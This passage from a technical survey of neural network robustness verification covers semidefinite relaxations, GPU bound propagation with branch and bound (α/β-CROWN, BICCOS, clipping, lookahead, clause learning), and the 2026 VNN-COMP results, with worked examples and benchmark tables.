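| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The partial method settled 49% more queries than DeepPoly and more than three times as many as the fuller version, which usually ran out of time. The exception was the network with bilinear and softmax layers, where the fuller version settled all 36 queries in an average of 6,485 seconds, while the partial method settled 29 in an average of 54 seconds. DeepPoly was the fastest of the three on many easy queries because it could settle them without the extra constraints.

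Most of the overall gain comes from the 8 × 100 network, which accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries. On three of the other five networks, the partial method settled at most three more queries than DeepPoly. The four networks with 36 queries each were tested on a single image, with four values of ε. All three versions ran inside Marabou, so the experiment does not compare the method with PRIMA or the leading branch-and-bound verifiers.

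## Semidefinite relaxations from small networks to larger ones

A semidefinite relaxation relates all of a network's neurons to one another, so the convex relaxation barrier does not apply to it. On the running example, the original version gives an upper bound of about 1.207, between the triangle relaxation's 1.5 and the exact value of 1. Standard solvers can solve the relaxation only for small networks, and most later work tries to keep the tightness with far less computation.

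### Replacing products with matrix entries

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start by describing a ReLU without splitting it into cases. The equation a = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a(a − z) = 0.

The last condition forces a to be either 0 or z, and the two inequalities make it the larger of them. An input range can also be written as a quadratic constraint, since 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 is equivalent to x² ≤ x.

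These conditions are exact but not convex, because they contain products of variables. The relaxation gives each product a variable of its own. For the running example, it starts from the table of all products of 1, x, y and a:

| | 1 | x | y | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | x | y | a |
| **x** | x | x² | xy | xa |
| **y** | y | xy | y² | ya |
| **a** | a | xa | ya | a² |

If every entry of this matrix is a separate variable, the conditions become linear. For example, a(a − y + x) = 0 means that the entry for a² equals the entry for ya minus the entry for xa.

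The entries still need a constraint that links them. An actual table of products has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first, but that condition is not convex either. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which means that for any weights w₁ to w₄, multiplying each entry by the weights of its row and column and adding the results never gives a negative number. Actual tables of products always meet this condition, because the total is the square of w₁ + w₂x + w₃y + w₄a. The relaxed set therefore contains everything the network can do, and a solver can optimise over it.

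### The running example

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the inner products of some set of vectors. So the relaxation replaces the numbers 1, x, y and a with vectors E, X, Y and A. The value of x is X·E, the entry for xy is X·Y, and E has length 1.

The condition x² ≤ x becomes X·X ≤ X·E, which puts X inside the ball of radius ½ centred on ½E. The same is true of Y. We can therefore write

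X = ½(E + p) and Y = ½(E + q), where p and q have length at most 1.

The pre-activation y − x becomes the vector Z = Y − X = ½(q − p). The ReLU condition becomes A·(A − Z) = 0, so A is perpendicular to A − Z. This places A on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to Z, and the largest possible value of A·E is ½(Z·E + |Z|). Adding X·E gives

output ≤ ½ + ¼(p + q)·E + ¼|p − q| ≤ ½ + ¼(|p + q| + |p − q|).

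The vectors p + q and p − q cannot both be long. By the parallelogram law, their squared lengths add up to 2|p|² + 2|q|², which is at most 4, so their lengths add up to at most 2√2. The upper bound is therefore

(1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.207.

The relaxation reaches this value when p and q are perpendicular and p + q points along E, which gives x = y ≈ 0.854 and a ≈ 0.354.

The improvement comes from the corner x = y = 1, where the triangle allows a = 0.5. In the semidefinite relaxation, X·E = 1 at that corner, which forces X to equal E. Y equals E for the same reason, so Z is the zero vector and a must be 0. At the centre of the square, the semidefinite relaxation allows a = 0.5, as every convex relaxation must. At other points x = y = t on the diagonal, it allows a to reach √(t(1 − t)). The cut a ≤ 1 − x is tighter near the corner x = y = 1, which is why one well-chosen cut proves the property and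 this relaxation does not.

### Relations between neurons

The same geometry constrains pairs of neurons. The example that introduced DeepPoly adds ReLU(s + t) and ReLU(s − t) for s and t in [−1, 1]. The true maximum is 2, and the triangle relaxation gives 3. In the semidefinite relaxation, the vectors for s + t and s − t obey the parallelogram law, so if one is longer, the other must be shorter. The semidefinite bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.414. Raghunathan and colleagues use this pair to show that the matrix condition couples the two neurons.

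The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the triangle relaxation grows with the number of inputs. For a layer of m neurons with random weights of 1 or −1 and d inputs, each between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation's bound on the sum of the neurons' outputs is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the ratio of the triangle bound to the semidefinite bound grows at least in proportion to √d.

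For one ReLU considered by itself, however, the triangle is at least as tight. If a neuron's bounds are −1 and 9, the triangle limits its output at z = 0 to 0.9, while the semidefinite relaxation allows 1.5. The two agree when l = −u. The semidefinite relaxation is tighter on the running example, even though that also has only one unstable neuron, because it uses the separate limits on x and y, whereas the triangle uses only the range of y − x. A verifier can add the triangle's top edge to the semidefinite program to get a bound at least as tight as either.

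### Tests on networks trained for other methods

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three fully connected digit classifiers, none trained specifically for it, at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify. The attack column shows the percentage that a gradient attack could get misclassified, so no sound method can have a lower percentage. The gradient bound, an earlier method, works only on networks with one hidden layer.

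| Hidden layers | Training | Attack | Semidefinite | Triangle | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | To minimise the gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| 500 | To minimise a linear relaxation | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| 200, 100 and 50 | Adversarial | 9% | 18% | 100% | n/a |

The two older methods worked only on networks trained for them, and even on those networks the semidefinite relaxation did better than both. For a typical image, 75% of the first network's neurons were unstable, compared with 20% of the second's, which explains why the triangle relaxation did so badly on the first. The exact solver MIPVerify timed out on many images and could only prove that the first network's error was at most 30%.

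The relaxation also depends on good bounds for the hidden neurons. In the vector picture, a hidden neuron's vector can be much longer than its value requires, and this extra length loosens the relaxation at the next layer. Bounding the neuron's value also bounds its vector's length. Without these bounds, the relaxation left more than 90% of images uncertified.

Each image took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, compared with five minutes for the triangle's linear program.

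### A solver that never stores the matrix

The matrix has a row and a column for each of the network's n neurons. Interior-point methods, the standard solvers for such problems, take time proportional to about n⁶ and memory proportional to n⁴. At 10,000 neurons they would need around ten petabytes of memory. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a first-order method, which improves its answer in many small steps along a gradient. The resulting solver, SDP-FO, needs memory proportional only to n.

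SDP-FO works on the dual problem, where any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound. The bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix. The solver estimates this eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and each multiplication is little more than a forward and backward pass through the network. The solver does not have to build the matrix, so the work suits graphics processors. It can also stop as soon as the bound proves the property.

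Using eigenvalue estimates would make the final bound unsound, so SDP-FO computes the eigenvalue for that bound with an exact method. This takes five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for an estimate.

The table gives percentages of 500 test images, for L-infinity regions. CNN-A has about 10,000 neurons and CNN-B about 20,000. None of the networks was trained to make verification easier.

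| Network | ε | Standard accuracy | Survived the attack | SDP-FO proved | Triangle proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.1 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, CNN-A | 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

The network in the first row is the adversarially trained one from 2018, whose certified share was previously 82%. On a small sample of matching problems, SDP-FO's bounds were slightly looser than an interior-point solver's when both solved the same relaxation. The improvement therefore came from tighter bounds on the hidden neurons, which SDP-FO took from CROWN instead of interval arithmetic.

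The semidefinite form also suits quadratic properties. Dathathri and colleagues verified that the images a generative network produced stayed within a set squared distance of the original. SDP-FO could do this for regions about 50 times as wide as those interval arithmetic could handle.

Memory no longer limited network size, but time and tightness still did. Verifying a single image on a convolutional network could take three hours on a graphics processor. The last attack and proof figures differ by 13 points for CNN-A on CIFAR-10 and 31 points for CNN-B, and preliminary tests on larger networks showed wider gaps.

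### Adding products of constraints

The relaxation's solution to the running example, with output 1.207, contains an impossible value. Since a ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1, the product a(1 − y) = a − ya can't be negative, but the matrix entry for a minus the entry for ya is −0.073.

Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio tightened the relaxation by adding constraints of this kind. Their method multiplies two linear inequalities together, then replaces each product of variables with its matrix entry. This gives a new linear constraint on the matrix. In the running example, two such constraints are enough to make a difference:

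a(1 − y) ≥ 0 and (a − y + x)(1 − x) ≥ 0.

Adding constraints formed by multiplying pairs of inequalities lowers the bound from 1.207 to (10 − √2)/8, or about 1.073. The number of possible products grows with the square of the number of inequalities, so Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio add them in stages. They also replace the single matrix for the whole network with smaller matrices that each cover neighbouring layers.

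A doubly non-negative relaxation includes these products from the start. It describes each neuron by two non-negative quantities, a and a − z, and each input limit by the input's distance from it. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite and all its entries to be non-negative. On the running example, the products beyond the two above don't tighten the bound, which remains 1.073.

This relaxation becomes exact if the matrix is required to equal BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries. This condition is convex, but even checking whether a given matrix satisfies it is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation is the simplest tractable approximation to it.

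Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, measured how close this approximation comes on small random networks with two inputs, each between −1 and 0.1. In their main test, on 100 networks with ten hidden neurons, their solver matched the exact mixed-integer optimum in 95% of cases. When they varied the width and depth, it reached the relaxation's own optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape. The relaxation was exact in all but two instances, so most of the misses came from the solver. The original semidefinite relaxation became steadily looser as the networks grew.

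The solver assumes that the matrix has rank at most two and searches for its factors directly. This requires far fewer variables, but the search is no longer convex and can stop at a local optimum. That can make verification unsound, because a value short of the relaxation's true optimum may not bound the network's output. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for multipliers that certify the solution as globally optimal. Their check never certified a wrong solution, and it failed to confirm a correct one in only 0.075% of cases.

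The check currently cancels much of the saving because it requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original. The speed results cover only the search for a solution, which took time that grew about linearly on a series of artificial networks. On the same series, the interior-point solver ran out of memory at 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Each input region was a single point, so the test measured how the solvers scale with network size, but not how they perform on difficult regions. Nobody yet knows whether the relaxation is usually exact on larger, trained networks.

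### Balls instead of boxes

All the results so far are for L-infinity boxes. A semidefinite relaxation has a further advantage when the input region is an L2 ball, because the ball is defined by a bound on a sum of squares, which the matrix can represent directly.

The running example shows the difference when the unit square is replaced with the disc of radius ½ inside it, where the network's maximum output is still 1. In the vector calculation, the separate limits on p and q become the single limit |p|² + |q|² ≤ 1. The lengths of p + q and p − q then sum to at most 2, so the bound is exactly 1. CROWN gives 1.207 on the same disc, even with the exact range of y − x.

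On real networks, bound propagation loses much more tightness. It builds its lines from a separate range for each neuron, so the lines have to hold even at the corners of the box around the ball, which are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Full semidefinite relaxations avoid this loss, but existing solvers take roughly cubic time and become impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons.

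Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, combine the two approaches. Their verifier propagates a ball alongside the usual ranges and keeps the slopes that bound propagation chooses. It changes only the constant term of each linear bound, which now has to hold over the ball instead of the box. Suppose a layer's pre-activations z lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ, and the verifier needs a lower bound on the weighted sum c·ReLU(z). For any slopes g and any λ > 0,

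c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½[λ(ρ² − |ẑ|²) + |φ|²/λ],

where φᵢ is the smallest of cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ and 0.

The formula comes from the dual of a semidefinite relaxation, but using it doesn't require a semidefinite solver. It adds only λ, one number per layer, which the verifier tunes by gradient steps. By comparison, a full semidefinite relaxation has about n² variables for a layer of n neurons.

The gain is easiest to see when the ball is centred at zero. To bound the sum of n ReLUs from above, both methods use half the sum of the pre-activations plus a constant. The constant is nρ/2 for a bound that must hold over the whole box, and √n·ρ/2 for one that must hold only over the ball. For 100 neurons, the constants are 50ρ and 5ρ. Chiu and colleagues proved that this constant can improve by at most a factor of √n, and that theirs is the best possible for the chosen slopes. Both results apply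 only to a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, and the evidence for whole networks is experimental.

### Results on networks trained to change slowly

The table shows the percentage of 200 test images that each method proved robust. The "attack limit" is the percentage that survived a gradient attack. The Lipschitz method bounds how far the output can move by multiplying the most that each layer can stretch a distance. α-CROWN tunes CROWN's lower lines with gradient steps, and β-CROWN adds branch and bound, here with a limit of 300 seconds.

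| Network | Neurons | L2 radius | Attack limit | SDP-CROWN | Lipschitz | β-CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 29% | 36% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 2.5% |

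On the largest network, which has 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, while β-CROWN took 289 seconds and proved far fewer images robust. On the smallest network, a full semidefinite relaxation was still much tighter than SDP-CROWN. It proved 53% of images robust but took about 0.3 hours per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN. The full relaxation was too slow for every other network in the study.

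These radii are not comparable with the L-infinity values in earlier tables, because in an L2 ball of radius 8/255, changing one colour value by 8/255 leaves no room to change any others.

The results also depend on the choice of networks. Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them to have a small Lipschitz constant, so that their outputs change slowly as the input changes. This is why the Lipschitz method, which took about a second per network, came within three points of SDP-CROWN on the large digit classifier. The retraining also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, to only 79% for the fully connected digit classifier.

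### Following the shape of the set

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that SDP-CROWN becomes much weaker on networks without this kind of training. A layer's weights usually turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, stretched in some directions and squeezed in others. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a new ball, or at best in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, and the enclosure can be far too wide in the squeezed directions.

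This happens even in the running example. The first layer turns the disc of inputs into a tilted ellipse of pre-activations x and y − x, about 2.6 times as long as it is wide. A disc that encloses this ellipse is therefore about 2.6 times too wide in the narrow direction. With that disc, SDP-CROWN's formula gives an upper bound of about 1.306, which is worse than CROWN's 1.207.

The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, fixes this by keeping the weights in the description of the set, requiring the pre-activations to equal Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. This description is exact for the first layer. Later layers inherit any looseness from earlier ones, but the linear step adds none. The method also tunes the slopes of its linear bounds. SDP-CROWN took these slopes unchanged from α-CROWN, even though they were chosen for a box.

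Keeping the weights brings back a large matrix that must be positive semidefinite. The method replaces this requirement with a stricter one that is easier to check: each diagonal entry must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any symmetric matrix that passes is positive semidefinite. The method also rescales the rows and columns, and tunes the scaling to reduce the loss of tightness. In a convolutional layer, only nearby pixels share a filter window, so most entries are zero and a graphics processor can skip them.

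The next table again gives percentages of images proved robust against L2 perturbations. "With splitting" means the method supplies the bounds for a branch-and-bound search, which was limited to 150 seconds. β-CROWN had the same limit.

| Network | Training | L2 radius | Attack limit | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | With splitting | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | Ordinary | 0.15 | 98% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 29.5% |
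| MNIST, small | Adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small | Ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | Adversarial | 32/255 | 63.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | Small Lipschitz constant | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 6% |

The original method was weak on the first four networks, and fell below β-CROWN on the adversarially trained CNN-A. The Lipschitz method proved nothing on any of the four. The affine-image method improved on SDP-CROWN by 17 to 57.5 points on these networks, but by only three points on ConvLarge, where the ball was already a good fit. It took about 25 seconds per image on CNN-A, three times as long as SDP-CROWN. Tuning the slopes, keeping the weights and tuning the scaling each tightened the bounds when Chiu and colleagues added them one at a time.

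The four networks are much smaller than ConvLarge, so these results do not yet show that the method works on a large network trained without regard to its Lipschitz constant.

Chiu and colleagues also derive a version of their bound for L-infinity boxes but report experiments only for L2 balls. The gain for boxes may well be smaller, because much of the improvement for balls comes from not enclosing the input region in a box, and an L-infinity region is already a box. However, the first layer usually maps that box to a region that isn't a box, so keeping the weights could still tighten the bounds.

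## Combined verifiers and the 2026 competition

Semidefinite methods use a lot of computation to get one tight bound. The verifiers that win competitions compute loose bounds quickly, then split the problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough to settle each one. The leading example, αβ-CROWN, won the annual verification competition in 2025 and 2026. It combines bound propagation with case splits, multipliers and cuts from constraint solvers.

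### Tuning the lower lines

CROWN gives each unstable ReLU one lower line, either a ≥ 0 or a ≥ z. Any line a ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is also valid, because αz never exceeds the larger of 0 and z, which is the ReLU's output. α-CROWN adjusts every α by gradient ascent to improve the final bound. Every choice of α in this range gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop optimizing at any time.

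The star-set example 3·ReLU(z) − z, with z in [−1, 1] and a true minimum of 0, shows the gain from optimizing the slope. Replacing ReLU(z) with a lower line αz gives the lower bound (3α − 1)z, whose minimum over the interval is −|3α − 1|. CROWN's two choices, α = 0 and α = 1, give −1 and −2. Gradient ascent moves α to ⅓, where the bound is exactly 0. An approximate star gives the same bound but requires a linear program.

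In the running example, the output's upper bound depends only on the ReLU's upper line, so changing α leaves the bound at 1.5.

### Splits as multipliers

In the running example, the output is x when the unstable neuron is inactive and y when it is active. Splitting on that neuron therefore lets two propagation passes, one per case, prove the upper bound of 1 without a solver.

Those two passes use ordinary propagation, which bounds the output over the whole square even though the active case contains only points with y ≥ x. This matters for other properties, such as the claim that the output is never below the average of x and y. In the active case, the margin is y − ½(x + y) = ½(y − x). Over the whole square, this expression can be as low as −½, at x = 1 and y = 0, but that point is outside the active case.

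*Beta-CROWN* (2021) enforces the condition with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that the verifier is free to choose. It subtracts β(y − x) from the margin. In the active case y − x is never negative, so the subtraction can only lower the margin, and a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin. The new expression is (½ − β)(y − x), with a minimum of −|½ − β| over the square. At β = ½ the bound is 0, which proves the claim for this case. (Setting α to ½ would prove it without any split, but the multiplier works the same way when α is not enough.)

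In general, suppose back-substitution gives the lower bound c·x + d, and the input box has centre x̂ and half-widths εⱼ. With one multiplier for each split neuron, the bound becomes

(c + Pβ)·x̂ + d + q·β − Σⱼ εⱼ|(c + Pβ)ⱼ|, with every β ≥ 0.

The matrix P and vector q come from carrying each split's condition back to the inputs. Back-substitution adds a hidden neuron's multiplier when it reaches that neuron's layer, which takes very little extra work. The verifier then tunes all the α and β values together.

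This formula connects the two families of methods. If the bounds on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as the linear program with triangles and split conditions. *Beta-CROWN* proves this by showing that the formula is the program's dual. Many earlier branch-and-bound verifiers called a linear-programming solver for each case. αβ-CROWN can approach the same bound with gradient steps, or stop early with a slightly looser one.

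### Cuts from solvers and from finished cases

Within each case, the convex relaxation barrier still limits these bounds. GCP-CROWN gets past it by adding cuts, which can relate neurons in different layers, and giving each cut its own multiplier. In the running example, the cut a ≤ 1 − x with a multiplier of 1 gives the output x + a an upper bound of x + a + (1 − x − a) = 1, which is exact without a split. An integer solver can supply cuts for larger networks.

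BICCOS gets its cuts from the search itself. Suppose a verifier has proved the property for every input that makes neurons 1 and 2 active and neuron 3 inactive. No counterexample can have that combination of states, so the verifier can rule it out everywhere else in the search. Let dᵢ be the variable from the mixed-integer encoding that is 1 when neuron i is active and 0 when it is inactive. The cut is then

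d₁ + d₂ − d₃ ≤ 1.

The excluded combination is the only whole-number assignment that violates this cut. Davis and Wu (2026) explain in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* that the cut also applies before the search has split those neurons. The relaxation then allows fractional values, and the cut removes points such as d₁ = d₂ = 0.9 and d₃ = 0.2.

For small networks, αβ-CROWN can instead give an integer solver the whole problem.

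### Why GPUs favour cheap bounds

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. Bound propagation suits a GPU well because every case needs the same matrix multiplications, so the verifier can process thousands of cases in one batch. Linear-programming solvers suit it less well because each step depends on the last and different cases need different sequences of steps.

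*Clip-and-Verify* compared the speed of its GPU method with that of the commercial solver Gurobi on one task, tightening neurons' bounds during the search. The GPU method took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations. Both had mean errors below 0.001.

That is a factor of about 880. Each further level of splitting at most doubles the number of cases, so the faster method can search nearly ten more levels in the same time. A slower method is worth using only if its tighter bounds end the search that much earlier.

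For the same reason, αβ-CROWN usually computes the hidden neurons' bounds only once, at the start. Recomputing them after each split could tighten them, but it is slow because there are far more hidden neurons than outputs. In one network described in *Clip-and-Verify*, it took about ten seconds per case.

The approach has done well against tighter relaxations. In the table below, β-CROWN proves 45.5% of CIFAR-10 images robust on the adversarially trained CNN-A and 47.0% on CNN-B, compared with 39.6% and 32.8% for the semidefinite solver SDP-FO. The test samples differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. β-CROWN averages about five seconds per proved image on CNN-A and eight on CNN-B, while SDP-FO could take hours. All figures in the table are percentages of images, and the last column is the most that any sound verifier could prove.

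| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with solver cuts | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A, adversarial | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, adversarial | 45.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A, mixed training | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, adversarial | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |

Cuts closed most of the remaining gap on the smaller networks. On CNN-B, 13.5% of images remain undecided even with every technique switched on.

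### Clipping away what is already proved

Clipping, the technique in the fifth column, lets the verifier tighten hidden-layer bounds without recomputing them. It reuses linear bounds that the verifier has already calculated.

In the running example, the output is at most ½(x + y + 1). This proves the property wherever x + y ≤ 1, so any counterexample must have x + y > 1. The smallest box around that region is still the whole square, and nothing has been gained yet. But if the verifier now halves the range of x, the condition does shrink the left half. With x at most ½, y must be above ½. In that smaller box y is never below x, so the neuron is stable and the output is y, which proves the property there. *Clip-and-Verify* applies its conditions after each split for this reason. (Halving the inputs still never proves a limit of exactly 1.)

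This version, called relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box with a closed formula and then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds of every neuron on the smaller box. For the network that needed ten seconds per case, this took 0.3 seconds.

Complete clipping keeps the slanted condition instead of replacing it with a box. To bound a neuron under one condition, it uses the multiplier formula above with a single β. The bound is piecewise linear in β, and the method finds its exact maximum by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

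The next table compares the versions when the verifier splits inputs. LSNC concerns the stability of a drone's controller, and NN4Sys contains networks for databases and video streaming. The times are totals over the properties proved.

| Benchmark | Clipping | Cases examined | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | None | 142.3 million | 115 |
| | Relaxed | 66.4 million | 98 |
| | Complete | 5.3 million | 84 |
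| ACAS Xu | None | 7.2 million | 281 |
| | Relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 |
| | Complete | 1.5 million | 169 |
| NN4Sys | None | 4.4 million | 1,581 |
| | Relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 |
| | Complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always examined the fewest cases, but it was the fastest only on LSNC. On NN4Sys, it removed 7% more cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long. On LSNC, it cut the number of cases by 96% but the time by only 27%.

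Complete clipping, the tighter version, helps most on very long searches. For one drone controller, it took 22 hours, compared with 58 for relaxed clipping. With a larger region, complete clipping finished in 29 hours, while the other versions reached the three-day limit.

Clipping also helps when the verifier splits neurons. Adding it to BICCOS raised the number of properties proved from 121 to 131 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet.

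### Choosing which neuron to split

A good first split can save more work than a tighter bound, because every later case builds on that split. BaBSR, a common rule for choosing splits, uses the current bounds to estimate how much each split would help. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard rule in αβ-CROWN, takes the best candidates from BaBSR, tries each one, and keeps the split that gives the best bounds.

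*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the trial to two levels of splits. The two-level trial takes longer, so the method uses it only near the top of the search tree and then returns to the ordinary rule.

The splitting score used in Marabou is higher for splits that help both cases. If a split makes p neurons stable in one case and q in the other, its score is pq/(p + q + 1). A split that stabilizes nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that stabilizes five in each scores 2.3. The unbalanced split would leave one case almost as hard as the original problem.

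The largest gain was on NAP, a benchmark of properties about patterns of neuron states. Marabou with BaBSR solved 30 of its 235 instances, and adding lookahead raised this to 47, or 57% more. That result came from a lookahead depth of 5, the best of several settings. At depths of 4 and 6, Marabou solved 36. On four networks that classify digits, with 500 instances each, the effect of lookahead ranged from three fewer instances solved to eleven more.

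The gains in αβ-CROWN were smaller because FSB already looks one level ahead. Lookahead solved two more instances across six networks and was 15% to 24% faster on properties that needed splitting.

Lookahead also slows down easy problems. With it, one NAP instance took 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22, though a hard NN4Sys instance took 66 seconds instead of 538.

### Clause learning

NeuralSAT searches like a modern logic solver. It treats each unstable neuron's state as a true-or-false variable, chooses states one at a time, and uses bound propagation to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is, NeuralSAT identifies which choices ruled it out and, like Ehlers's solver, records a clause that forbids that combination.

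If the combination from the BICCOS example fails, the clause is "neuron 1 is inactive, or neuron 2 is inactive, or neuron 3 is active". If the search later makes neurons 1 and 2 active, the clause forces neuron 3 to be active too, without computing new bounds. The clause expresses the same fact as the BICCOS cut, but a logic solver can draw conclusions from the clause, while the cut is used to tighten a relaxation.

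Shorter clauses are more useful because they rule out more activation patterns. A clause with three neurons rules out an eighth of all patterns, while one with ten rules out about a thousandth. Davis and Wu shorten clauses by looking for links between neurons before the search. They fix each unstable neuron in each of its states, run a quick bounding pass, and record which other neurons are forced into a particular state. If making neuron 1 active forces neuron 2 to be active, a clause that forbids both being active together with a third condition can omit neuron 2.

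Davis and Wu added this to Marabou and αβ-CROWN, both of which already learned from failed cases. Marabou proved 137 properties of digit classifiers instead of 102, and 124 on ACAS Xu instead of 99. On SafeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, it proved 24 more but found 21 fewer counterexamples, which they attribute to the changed search order.

With the method, αβ-CROWN proved one to four more properties on each of four image benchmarks. On CNN-B, the method cut the average number of cases by 71%, from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average proof time fell by only 10%. When a GPU can bound thousands of cases together, avoiding most of them saves little time. Marabou runs on CPUs and spends much longer on each case, so it gains more from avoiding cases.

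### How the competition works

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 edition, in which thirteen tools competed. Its regular track contained 3,373 instances from the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for.

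The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team chose one of three types:

- 64 virtual processors and no GPU;
- 32 virtual processors and an A10G GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory;
- 8 virtual processors and a V100 GPU with 16 gigabytes.

The eight highest-placed tools all used the A10G machine.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, and the rules cap the total at six hours per benchmark. The limit was 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance and 20 seconds for SafeNLP. A correct proof or counterexample within the limit earns 10 points, regardless of speed. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time.

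The points on each benchmark are then rescaled so that the best tool gets 100 and no tool gets less than 0. A benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080, and the highest possible total is 2,400.

When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a counterexample that the organisers can check. Rounding makes some of these checks contentious.

### Results

The table shows the regular track for eight of the thirteen tools. "Rejected" answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

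| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | αβ-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
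| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

αβ-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. Its share of the maximum score was almost the same as in 2025, when it scored 1566.9 out of 1,600. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had already observed that the best tools were converging on GPU bound propagation with branch and bound. In 2025 NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third.

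Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, tuned slopes, an integer solver and a GPU branch-and-bound search. It finished within 3% of a tool that a large group has developed for years, and none of its answers were rejected. Nearly all of its techniques were already published, so the result mainly shows how quickly an expert team with an AI coding tool can now reproduce and combine them. Bak also works on nnenum and is one of the competition's organisers.

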